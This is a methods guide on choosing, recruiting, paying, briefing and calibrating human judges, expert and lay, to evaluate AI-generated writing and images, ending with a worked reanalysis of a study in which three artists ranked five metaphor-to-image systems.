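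Results from an AI detector may partly explain why the two groups disagreed about the prompted models. The detector recognised 97% of the prompted passages as machine-made, but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. The more likely it rated a prompted passage to be machine-made, the less often the writers chose that passage, partly because such passages contained more clichés. The general readers did not mark these passages down, perhaps because they overlooked the clichés or didn't mind them.

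The judges' written reasons help separate the two. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) compared the explanations of the 28 writers with those of 131 lay judges. Lay judges often praised a passage because it flowed well or was easy to follow. The writers said more about the narrator's point of view, the imagery and the rhythm of the sentences, and quoted the text more often. Their explanations were also longer, averaging 126 words against the lay judges' 79.

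In one pair, a writer admired a passage for its odd, slangy voice, which suited a character who spent too much time online. A lay judge found the same passage too conversational and had to reread it. Both noticed the voice but wanted different things from it. In another case, a lay judge complained that the sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace were unbearably long. Wallace was known for very long sentences, so it would be a mistake to count them against the passage's likeness to his work. The complaint is still a valid report of how much the judge enjoyed reading the passage.

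So the wording of the question matters as much as the choice of judges. Judges can check likeness to an author against the original, and someone who knows the author well is likely to judge it better. "Better written" is vaguer, and the writers were not completely settled on what it meant either. When Chakrabarty and Dhillon later interviewed 21 of them, one worried about having judged mainly by readability and chosen the easier passage over the more unusual one.

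The writers had trained in similar programmes, which may also have given them similar tastes, and the human passages they judged were written by one another. Their higher agreement is therefore good evidence of a shared standard, but not of one that every novelist or editor would accept.

In *The Reader is the Metric*, Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025) looked for groups of readers in five existing datasets containing 1,471 stories and ratings from 101 people. They measured 17 features of each story, such as sentence length, range of vocabulary and changes in mood. For each reader, they trained a model to predict from these features which of two stories the reader had rated higher. They then grouped the readers by the features that mattered most in the predictions, without using information about who was an expert.

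This produced two groups. In the group of mostly lay readers, the most important features included sentence structure, vocabulary and readability. In the other, mostly critics and professional writers, the range of themes, the rhythm of the sentences and the emotional tone mattered more. Literature students fell into both groups.

The result fits the written reasons that Chakrabarty and Dhillon collected, but it is weaker evidence because the groups read different stories. Business students preferred the AI text in 58% of comparisons, while critics in one dataset preferred it in only 2%. But the students compared stories by a small AI model with stories by average human writers, whereas those critics compared AI stories with stories from *The New Yorker*. The critics might have agreed with the students if they had read the same stories. The difference in stories also affects the grouping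 itself, because a feature can predict someone's choices only if it varies among the stories that person read.

### Pictures with an answer key

A researcher can test whether the public misses things in pictures by asking a question with a right answer. Ha, Passananti and colleagues (2024), in *Organic or Diffused*, collected 280 artworks from 53 artists and made 350 images in the same seven styles with five AI generators. Participants each looked at 20 images and said who or what had made them. The table leaves out "not sure" answers.

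| Judges | Correct | Human art mistaken for AI | AI images mistaken for human art |
|---|---|---|---|
| 177 crowd workers from Prolific | 59% | 41% | 41% |
| 3,803 professional artists | 75% | 24% | 25% |
| 13 expert artists | 83% | 21% | 15% |

The crowd workers did only a little better than guessing, so they missed clues that the artists could use. The experts explained some of these clues when the team showed them six AI images that had fooled many of the other artists. In one watercolour, white details lay on top of dark paint, an effect that transparent watercolour can't produce. In a sketch, some of the lines looked like neither pencil nor charcoal. People who have never used these materials might not notice such errors even after a long look.

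These figures probably overstate how well artists in general can identify AI images. The 3,803 volunteered through artists' groups on social media, and Ha and colleagues chose the 13 experts because they had experience of identifying AI images. An illustrator hired for a study might do worse, especially on images from newer generators.

As with text, spotting AI images is a different skill from judging their quality. The experts sometimes called human art AI-generated because they had found a real mistake in it, such as a slightly misplaced shadow from a window latch in a painting of a moonlit bedroom. An automatic detector called Hive got 98% of the answers right, which suggests that the task doesn't require judging whether a picture is good.

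People can also like a picture and be wrong about whether a person or AI made it. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) asked people with different opinions of AI art to choose a favourite from a set of pictures. Among those with the lowest opinion of it, 47% chose an AI-made picture, and 80% of that group believed a person had made it. A study that measured quality by detection would treat these choices as errors, though they are good evidence of what people liked.

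### When both groups choose the same winner

Professionals and the public sometimes agree. In *PrefGen*, Mo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built a system that adapts images to one person's taste, using pictures that the person liked and disliked. Fifteen people with experience in visual design compared its images with those of rival systems and chose the one that better suited the user's taste, considering colour, style and the match with the prompt. PrefGen won more than 63% of the comparisons against each rival.

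The team repeated the test with 50 Prolific participants, who made 900 comparisons. PrefGen won again, taking 79% to 97% of the choices depending on the rival. Either panel alone would have identified the winner, though PrefGen's lead looked larger with the Prolific panel. Mo and colleagues suggest that crowd participants decide quickly and rely more on obvious features, such as colour. That did little harm in this task, because the judges could see the user's favourite pictures, and colour and style were a large part of what they had to match.

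The judges were guessing at someone else's taste rather than giving their own, so the experiment doesn't show that designers and the public like the same pictures. Such guesses can be very hard to get right. In a separate test, Mo and colleagues gave ten experts examples of pictures that a user had liked and disliked, then asked which of two new pictures the user preferred. The experts were right 98.7% of the time for simulated users, whose tastes followed a fixed list of likes and dislikes, but only 57.6% of the time for real people. Random guessing would give 50%.

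The real people's choices came from *Pick-a-Pic* (2023), a dataset in which people compared images made from their own prompts. *Pick-a-Pic* also asked other people to predict those choices, and they were right 68% of the time, compared with about 57% for random answers. A prompt leaves out much of what its writer had in mind, and even a skilled outside judge cannot recover it.

### Experts in the psychology of art

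Psychologists were comparing art experts with novices long before AI image generators appeared, and their results also depend on what people are asked to rate. *The Influence of Art Expertise and Training on Emotion and Preference Ratings* found that people with more expertise tended to give higher ratings for beauty and liking, but that experts and novices did not differ in how pleasant or stirring they found the works. Higher ratings from experts need not change the result of a comparison. If experts gave every picture an extra point, both groups would still have the same favourite.

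Mutter and Hübner (2024), in *The effect of expertise on the creation and evaluation of visual compositions*, ran two contests in which people arranged simple shapes into pictures, one for the most beautiful picture and one for the most creative. Experts and non-experts largely agreed about beauty, but when they judged creativity, only the experts' ratings predicted how creative the pictures' makers were. Participants assessed their own expertise, so the "experts" were not necessarily working artists.

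One explanation for such differences is that people tend to like what they can take in easily, while experts are more likely to set that first reaction aside and value things that take more effort, such as asymmetry or abstraction. Readers split in a similar way, with lay judges praising passages that were easy to follow. Experts may also judge more consistently. *Aesthetic Evaluation of Digitally Reproduced Art Images* describes an earlier study in which people rated the complexity of artworks twice, and the experts' ratings changed far less than laypeople's.

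The psychologist Teresa Amabile developed the consensual assessment technique, a method of measuring creativity that relies on expert judgement. A product counts as creative if suitable judges independently agree that it is. *A Decision Tree Based Methodology for Evaluating Creativity in Engineering Design* sets out her rules for judging. The judges should have experience in the field, work alone and see the products in random order. They should compare the products with one another, not with an outside standard, and should also rate qualities such as technical skill and visual appeal. *Random Forest Predicts Human Ratings of Creative Stories* calls the technique a "gold standard" for measuring creativity.

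The technique suits open-ended work because nobody has to define creativity in advance. But the result depends heavily on who counts as a suitable judge, and researchers disagree about that. Mutter and Hübner describe a study by Runco and colleagues in which experts gave lower ratings than students and failed to distinguish the most creative artworks from the least creative. Kaufman and Baer, however, argue that non-experts' ratings are valid only when they match experts' ratings.

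Agreement among judges can't settle whether a study needs professional artists. In *The Effect of Sadness on Visual Artistic Creativity in Non-Artists*, three psychology students judged drawings after 20 hours of training on theories of creativity. Their agreement was 0.92 for creativity and 0.80 for aesthetic value, on a scale where 1 is perfect. So people without a career in art can learn to apply a shared standard, but that standard may not be a professional artist's.

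### Matching the judges to the purpose

A researcher can usually choose the judges by deciding what the ratings are for.

| Purpose | Main judges | Question to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Professional usability | People who do that kind of work for a living | Could you deliver this to a client, and what would you change first? |
| Audience appeal | A large sample of the intended audience | Which of these do you prefer? |
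| Fidelity to a brief | The person who wrote the brief, if available | Is this what you asked for? |
| Visible defects | Careful viewers for obvious faults, professionals for technical ones | What is wrong, and where? |

To judge whether work is professionally usable, judges need experience with that kind of work. An oil painter may know little about what a children's publisher needs. Researchers use the word "expert" loosely, so the label alone doesn't show that judges have the right experience. The people *Pick-a-Pic* calls experts were friends and colleagues of the researchers. *K-Sort Arena* (2024), a public ranking of image and video generators, got its early votes from professors and graduate students in visual generation. They probably knew a great deal about how generators fail, but may not have known how to illustrate a magazine article.

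Some studies need several kinds of expertise. In *Generative AI configurations across creative phases*, three judges rated artworks that students had made with AI. One criterion was cultural accuracy, so the panel included someone with a background in cultural heritage or art history, alongside specialists in visual design and art education. Three illustrators might have judged the drawing well but missed a mistake in a traditional costume.

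A study of audience appeal needs judges from the audience, even when professionals could say more about the work. In contemporary dance, experts judge auditions and competitions, but Clements, Redding and colleagues (2018), in *Expertise in Evaluating Choreographic Creativity*, point out that dancers' livelihoods also depend on the opinions of ordinary audiences. The sample has to resemble the intended audience. College-educated Prolific users are a reasonable choice for judging a general-interest book cover but a poor one for a picture book aimed at four-year-olds. Automatic scores trained on human ratings also reflect the people who gave the ratings. *Human Preference Score v2* (2023), for example, is based on rankings by "average annotators rather than experts in the field", so a high score is better evidence of general appeal than of professional approval.

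The person who wrote a brief is the best judge of whether the work follows it, since others are poor at guessing what that person wanted. If the writer is unavailable, or the prompts come from a standard test set, raters can still check the work against the wording of the prompt. Nearly anyone can count the objects in a picture, but a printmaker can better judge whether it looks like a woodcut.

Many studies have more than one purpose, and reporting the results separately is safer than averaging them. *Seedream 2.0* (2025), a technical report on an image generator from the Chinese company ByteDance, used public reviewers for an overall ranking and professionals for three qualities. In the English test, the public ranked Seedream first overall. The professionals ranked it first for image structure but second for both visual appeal and match with the prompt. A single combined score would not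 have shown the two areas where another system did better.

A researcher can test which defects each group notices. Psychologists sometimes show people a painting beside a version with its composition deliberately spoiled, assuming that an expert should prefer the original. Researchers studying image generators could similarly add known faults to good pictures, such as a shadow that falls the wrong way or a chair with a missing leg. They would ask viewers to mark anything wrong, then point out the faults the viewers missed and ask whether each one would stop them from using the picture. Viewers who miss the shadow shouldn't be the only people checking for defects. If they still don't care once they know about it, an artist's objection to the shadow is a poor guide to what that audience will like.

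## Recruiting, briefing and calibrating professional raters

In *TASTE*, Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) describe in unusual detail how they found professional designers, agreed terms with them and explained the job. Ten designers compared the work of four image generators: FLUX.2 max, GPT Image 1.5, Nano Banana 2 and Seedream 5.0 Lite. The prompts asked for ordinary commercial work, such as posters, logos, invitations and Instagram posts.

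The team split the designers at random into two groups of five. The first group's prompts gave the purpose of the piece and the style wanted, and these designers judged overall preference, mood and tone, visual hierarchy (how clearly the design shows what matters most), colour harmony and typography. The second group's prompts gave the purpose and a literal description of the layout, and these designers judged overall preference, whether the colours were as described, whether the positions were as described, and whether the requested text appeared correctly. Each of the nine criteria had its own set of 80 prompts. For every prompt, a designer compared the four images in all six possible pairs, and the team turned the results into a ranking.

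### Defining the skill

All ten designers list brand design among their skills, which suits logos and social media posts. Only one lists print or presentation design, although the prompts included flyers, cards and presentations. Each designer belonged to only one group, so the other group had nobody with that specialty. A brand designer can judge most aspects of a flyer well but might not notice text too close to the edge where the printer will trim the paper.

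*The Human Creativity Benchmark* (Hopkins, Nulty and colleagues, 2026) matched evaluators to the work more closely. Video editors judged product videos, web designers judged landing pages and brand designers judged brand images. Closer matching requires more people, and this study used 28 evaluators to cover five fields.

Researchers can also define the required skill by the task. *DrawAI* (Cao, Kong et al., 2026) tested whether AI systems could turn a flat picture into a file whose parts can be moved and edited. It required its five judges to have at least two years' experience editing vector graphics, slides, diagrams or scientific figures. Someone who draws figures for a laboratory could meet that requirement without being a designer.

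Professionals can also help choose the criteria. Zhu and colleagues took theirs from pilot interviews with designers in the same pool from which they later recruited raters. The designers distinguished the craft of the lettering from whether the right words appeared, so the study has a criterion for each. Raters are likely to understand criteria drawn from their own working habits, but such a list can still miss what a client or reader cares about. This one left out accessibility and suitability for the audience, which the team acknowledges designers consider in practice.

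### Finding candidates and checking their work

Researchers often start with people they know, as Karpinska and colleagues did with their first three English teachers. These people are easy to reach and probably take the job seriously, but they may want to please the researcher, and another team can't hire them to repeat the study. Other teams can hire through an open marketplace such as Upwork, where Chakrabarty and colleagues found their three artists, but the researcher then has to do all the vetting.

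Zhu and colleagues recruited through Contra, a professional network. Candidates had either taken part in earlier research by Contra Labs, the network's research operation, or passed its eligibility screening. The team chose people whose profiles and past client work showed professional experience in graphic design. The ten recruits had between 4 and 10 years' experience. Some had completed dozens of paid projects through Contra, while others had a short history there but were chosen for their portfolios.

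Contra also sells this kind of evaluation. Contra Labs' *Creative Human Data*, a sales page for AI companies, offers professionals' rankings and scores as "expert input, not crowd labor". The paper by Zhu and colleagues has six authors, three of whom work for Contra. The company gains if readers conclude that professional judgement is valuable and automatic judges are a poor substitute, and the paper supports both conclusions. Contra has no obvious reason to favour one of the four generators, so the conflict of interest matters less for the rankings. The team has released the ratings, so others can check the analysis.

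A portfolio shows that someone can make good work, which is a related but different skill from judging it. The most useful pieces are commissions similar to the study's prompts, and it helps to ask which parts the candidate did. A short paid trial can test judgment directly. The researcher shows the candidate a few images, some with known faults, and asks for a choice and a reason.

If a study needs people who notice defects, it is reasonable to reject a candidate who overlooks a missing chair leg in such a trial. But researchers can easily misuse the trial by rejecting candidates whose taste differs from their own, such as those who like louder colours. The panel will then agree because the researchers selected people with similar taste.

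The size of the panel also affects how well each rater can learn the task. For Springboards' *Creativity Benchmark*, which tested AI-written marketing ideas, 678 advertising professionals made 11,012 comparisons, or about 16 each. That gives each rater little time to learn the task and researchers little evidence of the rater's consistency. Zhu and colleagues' designers each made about 2,000 comparisons, enough to study one designer's habits in detail, but each designer also has far more influence on the result.

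### Agreeing pay

Pay for expert judges varies between studies. *DesignPref* (Peng, Bigham and Wu, 2025) recruited 20 designers through a university mailing list and online platforms to compare AI-generated app screens. It required only one year of professional experience in interface design and paid $15.55 an hour. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) paid about $10 an hour to 15 people with experience in photography, AI images and assessing visual quality.

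| Study | Judges | Approximate pay per hour | Work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | 10 graphic designers | $90 | Compare images, four to a prompt |
| Karpinska and colleagues | 3 English teachers | $20 | Score short stories |
| Peng and colleagues | 20 interface designers | $15.55 | Choose between two app screens |
| Zhao and colleagues | 15 image specialists | $10 | Write and check questions about images |

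Zhu and colleagues hired ten designers, who each worked 13 hours in the layout group or 16 in the style group, spread over a week. At $90 an hour, they cost about $13,000 for 21,600 comparisons, or about 60 cents per comparison. They had about 24 seconds per comparison, including the time spent reading prompts and getting used to the task.

Peng and colleagues designed their task to take about 90 minutes. Each designer compared 600 pairs, so if the estimate was right, they spent an average of about nine seconds on each pair and earned about 4 cents for it. That is less than the 5 cents Otani and colleagues paid crowd workers to rate a picture, even though the designers' hourly rate was respectable. The hourly rate alone is therefore a poor guide to how much attention each judgement received.

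A high rate doesn't guarantee that raters will agree, either. Alpha was about 0.19 for the overall rankings in the $90 study and 0.25 for the choices in the $15.55 one, though the tasks were too different for this to show that pay has no effect. The better argument for paying market rates is that they attract a wider range of raters. A designer with a full schedule of client work will probably turn down $15.55 an hour, which leaves students, beginners and people in places where that is good money. Some of them may be excellent judges, but a sample drawn only from them can't be assumed to represent established professionals.

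Paying raters per item rewards speed, as it did on Mechanical Turk. Hourly pay gives them no reason to hurry but makes the total cost hard to predict. Zhu and colleagues paid a flat fee for the project. Raters on a flat fee still earn more per hour by working faster, but they have agreed to a fixed amount of work and have professional reputations to protect. The researcher should time a pilot before setting the fee, because underestimating how long the work takes lowers the hourly rate and makes rushing more likely.

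### Writing the brief

A brief has to explain what the pictures are for and what standard to apply. Zhu and colleagues told their designers to expect "the kind of asset a brand would actually post, print, or ship" and appealed to their trained eye for layouts that look close but still feel wrong. This uses the experience the team was paying the designers for, and they probably found it more natural than a long list of rules. It works less well when raters have to apply labels they don't use in their jobs.

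One such label was "hallucination", which here meant something in the image that the prompt didn't call for. The designers marked each image as having none, a minor one or a major one. The guidance defined a major hallucination as something unrelated to the prompt, and a minor one as an element that had changed but was still related. Even so, one designer labelled 3% of images "major" and another 26%. Examples of borderline minor and major cases might have helped more than a longer definition.

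Zhu and colleagues also tried to make sure that designers read the prompt. Before each set of comparisons, a screen showed the prompt without the images, along with a 20-second countdown. The designers then clicked a button to see the first pair, with the prompt still visible. A screen like this can't force raters to read the prompt, but it gives them a chance to form an idea of what the client wants before a striking image can influence them. The comparisons had no time limit, though the team advised spending about two minutes per prompt.

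The researcher must also decide whether to tell raters that the work is AI-generated. Zhu and colleagues did so in the first sentence of the brief. Telling raters saves them from wasting effort, as the English teachers did, looking for a writer's meaning in muddled stories. It also lets people who object to AI turn the job down. But raters' opinions of AI can then affect their scores.

The contract should specify how the ratings will be used. Zhu and colleagues' contract covered research, product development and release to outsiders. This is important for artists because ratings can be used to train AI models, and an artist who is happy to criticise a generator's images may not want to help improve it.

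### Practising before the real ratings

Karpinska and colleagues included all their teachers' ratings, even those for the first 10 to 20 stories, which the teachers needed to calibrate their ratings. Up to a tenth of the first 200 stories may therefore have less reliable scores. Raters who judge only 20 items might never finish calibrating.

The remedy is a practice round whose ratings are discarded. Cao and colleagues gave their five experts a shared tutorial and 20 practice examples, and left those examples out of the analysis. Twenty is also the top of the teachers' range, but that range is a rough guide at best, because the teachers were recalling how long they took to get used to scoring stories on four scales. For pictures, a researcher could continue the practice round until raters stop changing their minds about the earlier examples.

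Cao and colleagues' experts later agreed fairly well, with alphas from 0.66 to 0.78 for different parts of the task. The questions contributed to this because they were specific and mostly had the answers "yes", "partial" and "no". The practice may have helped too, but the team didn't test a group without it, so the size of its effect is unknown.

Zhu and colleagues paid designers for the time they spent getting used to the task, but describe no separate practice round. They attribute the wide range in the use of "major hallucination" to differences in calibration. Peng and colleagues found an even wider range in how designers used "much better". One designer chose the milder "better" for only 6% of pairs, while another chose it for 99.5%. These two designers could prefer the same screens and still report very different strengths of preference.

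Practice examples should cover the whole range of quality raters will see. The teachers had to readjust their scales when they moved from human stories to much worse ones by GPT-2, and they suggested that seeing both together would have been easier. They also asked for a standard scoring guide. In a study of image generators, the practice set could include a strong and a weak result from each system, made from prompts not used in the main task.

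It helps to ask raters after the practice round what they think the scores mean. Karpinska and colleagues asked each teacher what counted as a 5 and as a 1, but only in interviews of about ten minutes after each set of stories. The same questions would be more useful before the real ratings begin, while there is still time to correct a misunderstanding.

### Rating blind, and at a reasonable pace

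Blind rating means hiding information that could bias the judges. Zhu and colleagues used code names for the generators so that nobody could favour a well-known brand. Cao and colleagues hid each item's AI system, file origin and automatic scores, and showed each expert the items in a different random order. Random order spreads the effects of tiredness and practice across the systems. In side-by-side comparisons, the researcher should also randomise which image appears on the left.

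Code names can bias raters who see them. After 50 weak posters from "Falcon", a designer may expect the next one to be weak too. Showing no name, or a new one for each prompt, avoids this.

The designers who had to judge whether a poster had the colours and text the client requested needed to see the request. Judges who only decide which picture looks better may not need the prompt. Contra's *Methodology* for Creative Arena, its public ranking of AI models, lists prompts among the things that judges don't see.

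The daily workload is harder to settle. Zhao and colleagues limited each expert to 30 images a day to reduce fatigue. The designers in Zhu and colleagues' style group judged 400 prompts in a week, or about 57 prompts and 229 images a day if they worked every day. But they only had to choose left or right, whereas Zhao and colleagues' experts had to study each image, write a question about it and supply the possible answers. The limit of 30 therefore need not apply to simple comparisons. A researcher can check for fatigue by repeating a few early items late in the day and seeing whether the answers change.

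Zhao and colleagues also brought their experts into a laboratory with a 4K monitor and standard lighting. This makes sense when raters are looking for blur or faint visual noise. Designers who work remotely use whatever screens they have, which adds some variation but lets researchers hire people in several countries, as Zhu and colleagues did.

### Discussing disagreements

Two of the English teachers settled about 80% of their 60 disputed cases in meetings that are a good model for such discussions. One of the researchers led two Zoom sessions of about two hours each. The teachers first rated each story again without seeing their old scores, which exposed simple lapses before any discussion began. Where they still disagreed, each teacher explained their score.

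Many of the explanations concerned something that one teacher had missed or understood differently. Sometimes the prompt called for a particular style, and only one teacher took it into account. Some stories began with a comment from the writer, which one teacher counted as part of the story and the other ignored. Discussion helps with differences like these because it gives a rater new information or reveals a gap in the instructions. The disagreements that remained came from one teacher being stricter than the other.

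Discussion helps less when raters notice the same things but differ in taste. Hopkins and colleagues give the example of an advertising image that one professional found "editorial and stylish" and another thought looked cheap, though neither had misread the prompt. If they talked until one of them gave way, the new score would reflect who was more persuasive, senior or stubborn. Hopkins and colleagues argue that reconciling judgements or taking a majority vote may be the wrong approach in such cases, because there is no true answer.

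Raters who change their scores after a discussion may be correcting a mistake or politely conceding. Asking each person to write down why they changed their score helps to separate the two. "I hadn't seen the second shadow" is a correction, but "I can see your point" may not be. The raters can also judge new images privately. They learned something from the discussion if they apply the rule they agreed on, but probably didn't if they go back to their old preferences.

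The best time for raters to discuss what the labels mean is straight after the practice round, when it won't affect any real data. They should then work alone. If the study needs a single answer for each item, the panel can discuss ties at the end, as Cao and colleagues' experts did once their independent ratings were locked. The researcher should keep and report the original scores, because agreement after a meeting doesn't show how often raters would agree without one.

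Discussion is also slow. The teachers' meetings took about four minutes per case, so discussing all 400 stories on all three scales would have taken them 80 hours. Asking raters for written reasons takes less time and puts no pressure on them to agree. Peng and colleagues asked their 20 designers to explain their choices on 106 closely divided pairs, and 13 did, taking about three hours each. Many of the differences were matters of taste, such as dark or light backgrounds and dense or sparse layouts, which discussion was unlikely to settle.

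### Artists' views of AI

Some artists see image generators as a threat to their work and others earn money by using them, and either could affect their ratings. In November 2025, Hopkins and colleagues surveyed 50 creative professionals on Contra. Two thirds said that using AI had raised their earnings, and 80% thought it would enhance creativity. Half also expected it to replace some creative tasks, so some had reasons both to welcome AI and to fear it.

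The survey doesn't show what artists in general think, because freelancers on a network that sells services to AI companies may be unusually comfortable with AI. The recruitment pitch can also narrow the range of views. Contra Labs invites freelancers to "shape smarter tools" with their feedback, which is unlikely to attract an illustrator who wants nothing to do with AI. Fair pay and an honest brief won't attract such people either. Researchers can at least record how many candidates decline and ask them why, so that readers know whose views are missing.

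How much an artist's hostility to AI art matters depends on the comparison. If every image comes from a generator, an artist who dislikes all AI work can still rank the four images sensibly, as Zhu and colleagues' designers had to do. The same artist might reject far more of the images as unusable, which would distort a failure rate. The risk is greatest when human and AI work appear together, because the artist may mark down whatever seems machine-made. Hiding the labels only partly prevents this, since the professional artists tested by Ha and colleagues could tell AI images from human art about 75% of the time. Hiding them is still worthwhile, because people who dislike AI art in general can like a particular example when they don't know where it came from, as many did in *Beauty Is Human*.

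In *Creativity in the Age of AI* (2024), experts rated designs that people made with AI support as 13% more creative than designs made without it, but found no difference in usefulness or visual appeal. Because the designs themselves differed, this comparison can't isolate the effect of an AI label. To measure that effect, a researcher could show all the raters the same pictures, telling a randomly chosen half of the raters that AI made them and the other half that a person did. Any average difference in scores beyond chance would then come from the label. The researcher should tell the raters about the deception afterwards.

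A preference for one generator is a bigger threat to a ranking than a general opinion of AI. A designer who uses a generator every day may recognise its lighting or the typefaces it often uses, even with its name hidden. By the end of the week, each designer in Zhu and colleagues' style group had seen 400 images from each generator, which is plenty to learn what its images look like. The researcher can't remove a generator's style from its images, because the style is part of what the designers are judging.

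Recognizing which system made an image is a problem only if it changes the rater's choice. Before hiring, the researcher can ask candidates which generators they use and whether any AI company pays them. After all the ratings are in, the researcher can ask each rater to guess which system made a few of the images. Asking earlier would encourage raters to look for clues. If a rater correctly identifies their usual tool and also ranks it much higher than the other raters do, the researcher can recalculate the results without that rater. The rater may simply have chosen a good tool, so it is fairest to report the results both with and without them.

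## Example: three artists compare five image systems

*I Spy a Metaphor* (Chakrabarty and colleagues, 2023), the source of the pigsty bedrooms, asked three professional artists to compare five ways of turning a written metaphor into a picture. The image generators it tested are long out of date, so it no longer matters much which one did best. But the method is simple enough for other researchers to copy, and the paper includes enough figures to check how the measures behave.

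### From a metaphor to five pictures

An image generator given only the sentence "My lawyer is a shark" has to infer that the lawyer is fierce, choose objects that convey this and combine them in one scene. Chakrabarty and colleagues used the language model GPT-3 for the first two steps. Their prompt contained five metaphors, each with a three-part example answer. For the lawyer, the parts were the objects to include (a lawyer and a shark), the implied meaning (fierce) and a description of a scene (a shark in a suit, with a suitcase, fierce eyes and pointed teeth). GPT-3 then wrote the same three parts for a new metaphor, and the description became the prompt for the image generator. Having a model write out intermediate steps in this way is called chain-of-thought prompting.

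The team tested two generators, OpenAI's DALL·E 2 and the open-source Stable Diffusion 2.1. Each received only the metaphor in one system and GPT-3's description in another. A fifth system gave the description to a version of Stable Diffusion that also uses the prompt's grammatical structure. Nobody corrected the descriptions or removed bad pictures before the artists saw the images.

The choice of test metaphors may have favoured the combination of GPT-3 and DALL·E 2. The 100 metaphors were a random sample from the team's existing collection of 1,540. To build that collection, three experts had examined pictures that DALL·E 2 made from GPT-3's descriptions and thrown out the poor ones. A metaphor with no surviving picture could not have stayed in the collection, so the test probably left out the metaphors this combination handled worst. The size of the advantage is hard to judge, partly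 because experts had edited 29% of the descriptions for the collection, while the artists judged pictures made from unedited ones.

### The artists' task

The three artists had experience in concept illustration and visual arts. The team chose them over crowd workers because of the earlier research on ratings of text. The artists set their own rate of $20 an hour, and the team told them the work was for research. The paper doesn't report their total hours. If each set of five pictures took five minutes, each artist would have worked a little over eight hours, and the panel would have cost about $500.

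For each metaphor, an artist saw the five pictures in shuffled order and ranked them by how well they represented the metaphor, typing their numbers from best to worst. The artist could suggest improvements in five text boxes under each picture. Each suggestion had to be a single change, such as adding, removing, moving or replacing an object, or altering its colour or size. Instead of suggesting changes, artists could mark a picture "Perfect", or "Lost Cause" if it was not worth repairing.

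The team turned these answers into three measures. A system's average rank is its mean place across 300 rankings, one from each artist for each metaphor. Its failure rate is the share of its 300 verdicts that were Lost Causes. Its edit count is the average number of changes per verdict, with a Perfect picture counted as 0 changes and a Lost Cause as 5.

The written suggestions also helped the team work out whether an error came from GPT-3 or the image generator. One metaphor compared crickets to living shadows on a moonless night. GPT-3's description mentioned the moonless sky and the shadows, but the image generator produced a moon and no shadows. An artist asked for the moon to be removed and a shadow added to the crickets. Another metaphor compared a man to a butterfly waiting for the first frost. The generator followed GPT-3's description closely, but the description left out the man,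 and an artist asked for a male figure in the background. A low rank would have shown only that these pictures were worse than others.

### What the artists preferred

DALL·E 2 with GPT-3's descriptions came first on every measure.

| System | Average rank | First places | Lost Causes | Edit count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion, metaphor only | 3.82 | 7.3% | 31.6% (95) | 2.25 |
| Stable Diffusion, description | 3.40 | 10.0% | 23.3% (70) | 1.83 |
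| Stable Diffusion, description and grammar | 3.05 | 14.0% | 18.3% (55) | 1.57 |
| DALL·E 2, metaphor only | 2.76 | 24.0% | 16.6% (50) | 1.44 |
| DALL·E 2, description | 1.96 | 44.6% | 6.0% (18) | 0.76 |

The paper reports Lost Causes only as percentages, but each system received 300 verdicts, so the counts are easy to recover. For example, 95 out of 300 is 31.67%, which the team evidently truncated to 31.6% instead of rounding up. With three judges and 100 metaphors, the smaller differences between failure rates have a considerable margin of error.

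If the artists had ordered the pictures at random, every system would have had an average rank of about 3. The winner's average of 1.96 means that it typically placed above three of its four rivals. It came first in 134 rankings, fewer than half, but its average place in the rest was about 2.7, so it seldom did very badly.

The choice of image generator affected the rankings more than GPT-3's descriptions did, though Chakrabarty and colleagues present the result as a success for combining a language model with an image generator. The descriptions improved the average rank by 0.42 places for Stable Diffusion and 0.80 for DALL·E 2. Switching from Stable Diffusion to DALL·E 2 improved it by 1.06 places with bare metaphors and by 1.44 with descriptions. Even without GPT-3, DALL·E 2 ranked above both Stable Diffusion systems that used it.

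The published examples suggest one reason the descriptions helped. When the prompt was just "My heart is a library", both generators produced misspelt lettering, apparently because they treated the sentence as words to print. A description of a scene made this less likely. Despite the shuffling, the artists could probably recognise the systems that kept producing gibberish. This may have done little harm, because gibberish is a good reason to rank an illustration low.

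### Taking the edit count apart

The edit count seems to measure how much work a picture needs, but much of it comes from pictures on which the artists suggested no changes at all. Because each Lost Cause counts as five edits, the average has two parts:

edit count = 5 × failure rate + (1 − failure rate) × edits per remaining picture

Plain Stable Diffusion received 95 Lost Causes among its 300 verdicts. These contribute 5 × 95/300, or about 1.58, to its edit count of 2.25. The other 0.67 comes from changes the artists wrote down, about one for each of the 205 remaining verdicts. The same calculation for all five systems gives the figures below.

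| System | Edit count | Part from Lost Causes | Part from written changes | Written changes per remaining picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion, metaphor only | 2.25 | 1.58 | 0.67 | 0.98 |
| Stable Diffusion, description | 1.83 | 1.17 | 0.66 | 0.87 |
| Stable Diffusion, description and grammar | 1.57 | 0.92 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| DALL·E 2, metaphor only | 1.44 | 0.83 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| DALL·E 2, description | 0.76 | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.49 |

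The artists wrote almost the same number of changes, about 200, for each of the three Stable Diffusion systems, so most of the difference between those systems' edit counts comes from the score of 5 given to each Lost Cause. The edit count falls by 1.49 from the worst of these systems to the best, and Lost Causes account for 1.28 of that.

The failure rate and the edit count are therefore not independent evidence. When a system has fewer Lost Causes, its edit count usually falls too, even if the artists find just as much to correct in its other pictures. If both columns put the systems in the same order, much of that agreement is the same information counted twice. The average rank adds more because the artists gave it separately, but it still partly overlaps with the failure rate, since they presumably put most of the pictures they considered hopeless near the bottom.

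The team had good reason to count Lost Causes, because otherwise a system could have improved its edit count by producing hopeless pictures instead of flawed ones. But the score of 5 is arbitrary because it is the number of text boxes, not an estimate of the work involved. A picture that an artist gives up on may need to be redrawn completely. If the score were 10, the same answers from the artists would give a gap of about 2.77 between the worst and best systems, instead of 1.49.

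The number of written changes per remaining picture is also useful. The best system's usable pictures needed about half as many changes as plain Stable Diffusion's. If anything, this comparison favors Stable Diffusion, because it leaves out that system's many worst pictures.

It is not entirely clear whether the published edit counts include Lost Causes. The paper's main text says that each Lost Cause counts as five edits. But the table's caption gives the percentage of Lost Causes and then describes the last column as the average number of edits needed "to make the image perfect otherwise", which could mean that the column excludes them. If it does, plain Stable Diffusion's usable pictures needed 2.25 edits on average instead of about one, and its average with Lost Causes included would be about 3.1.

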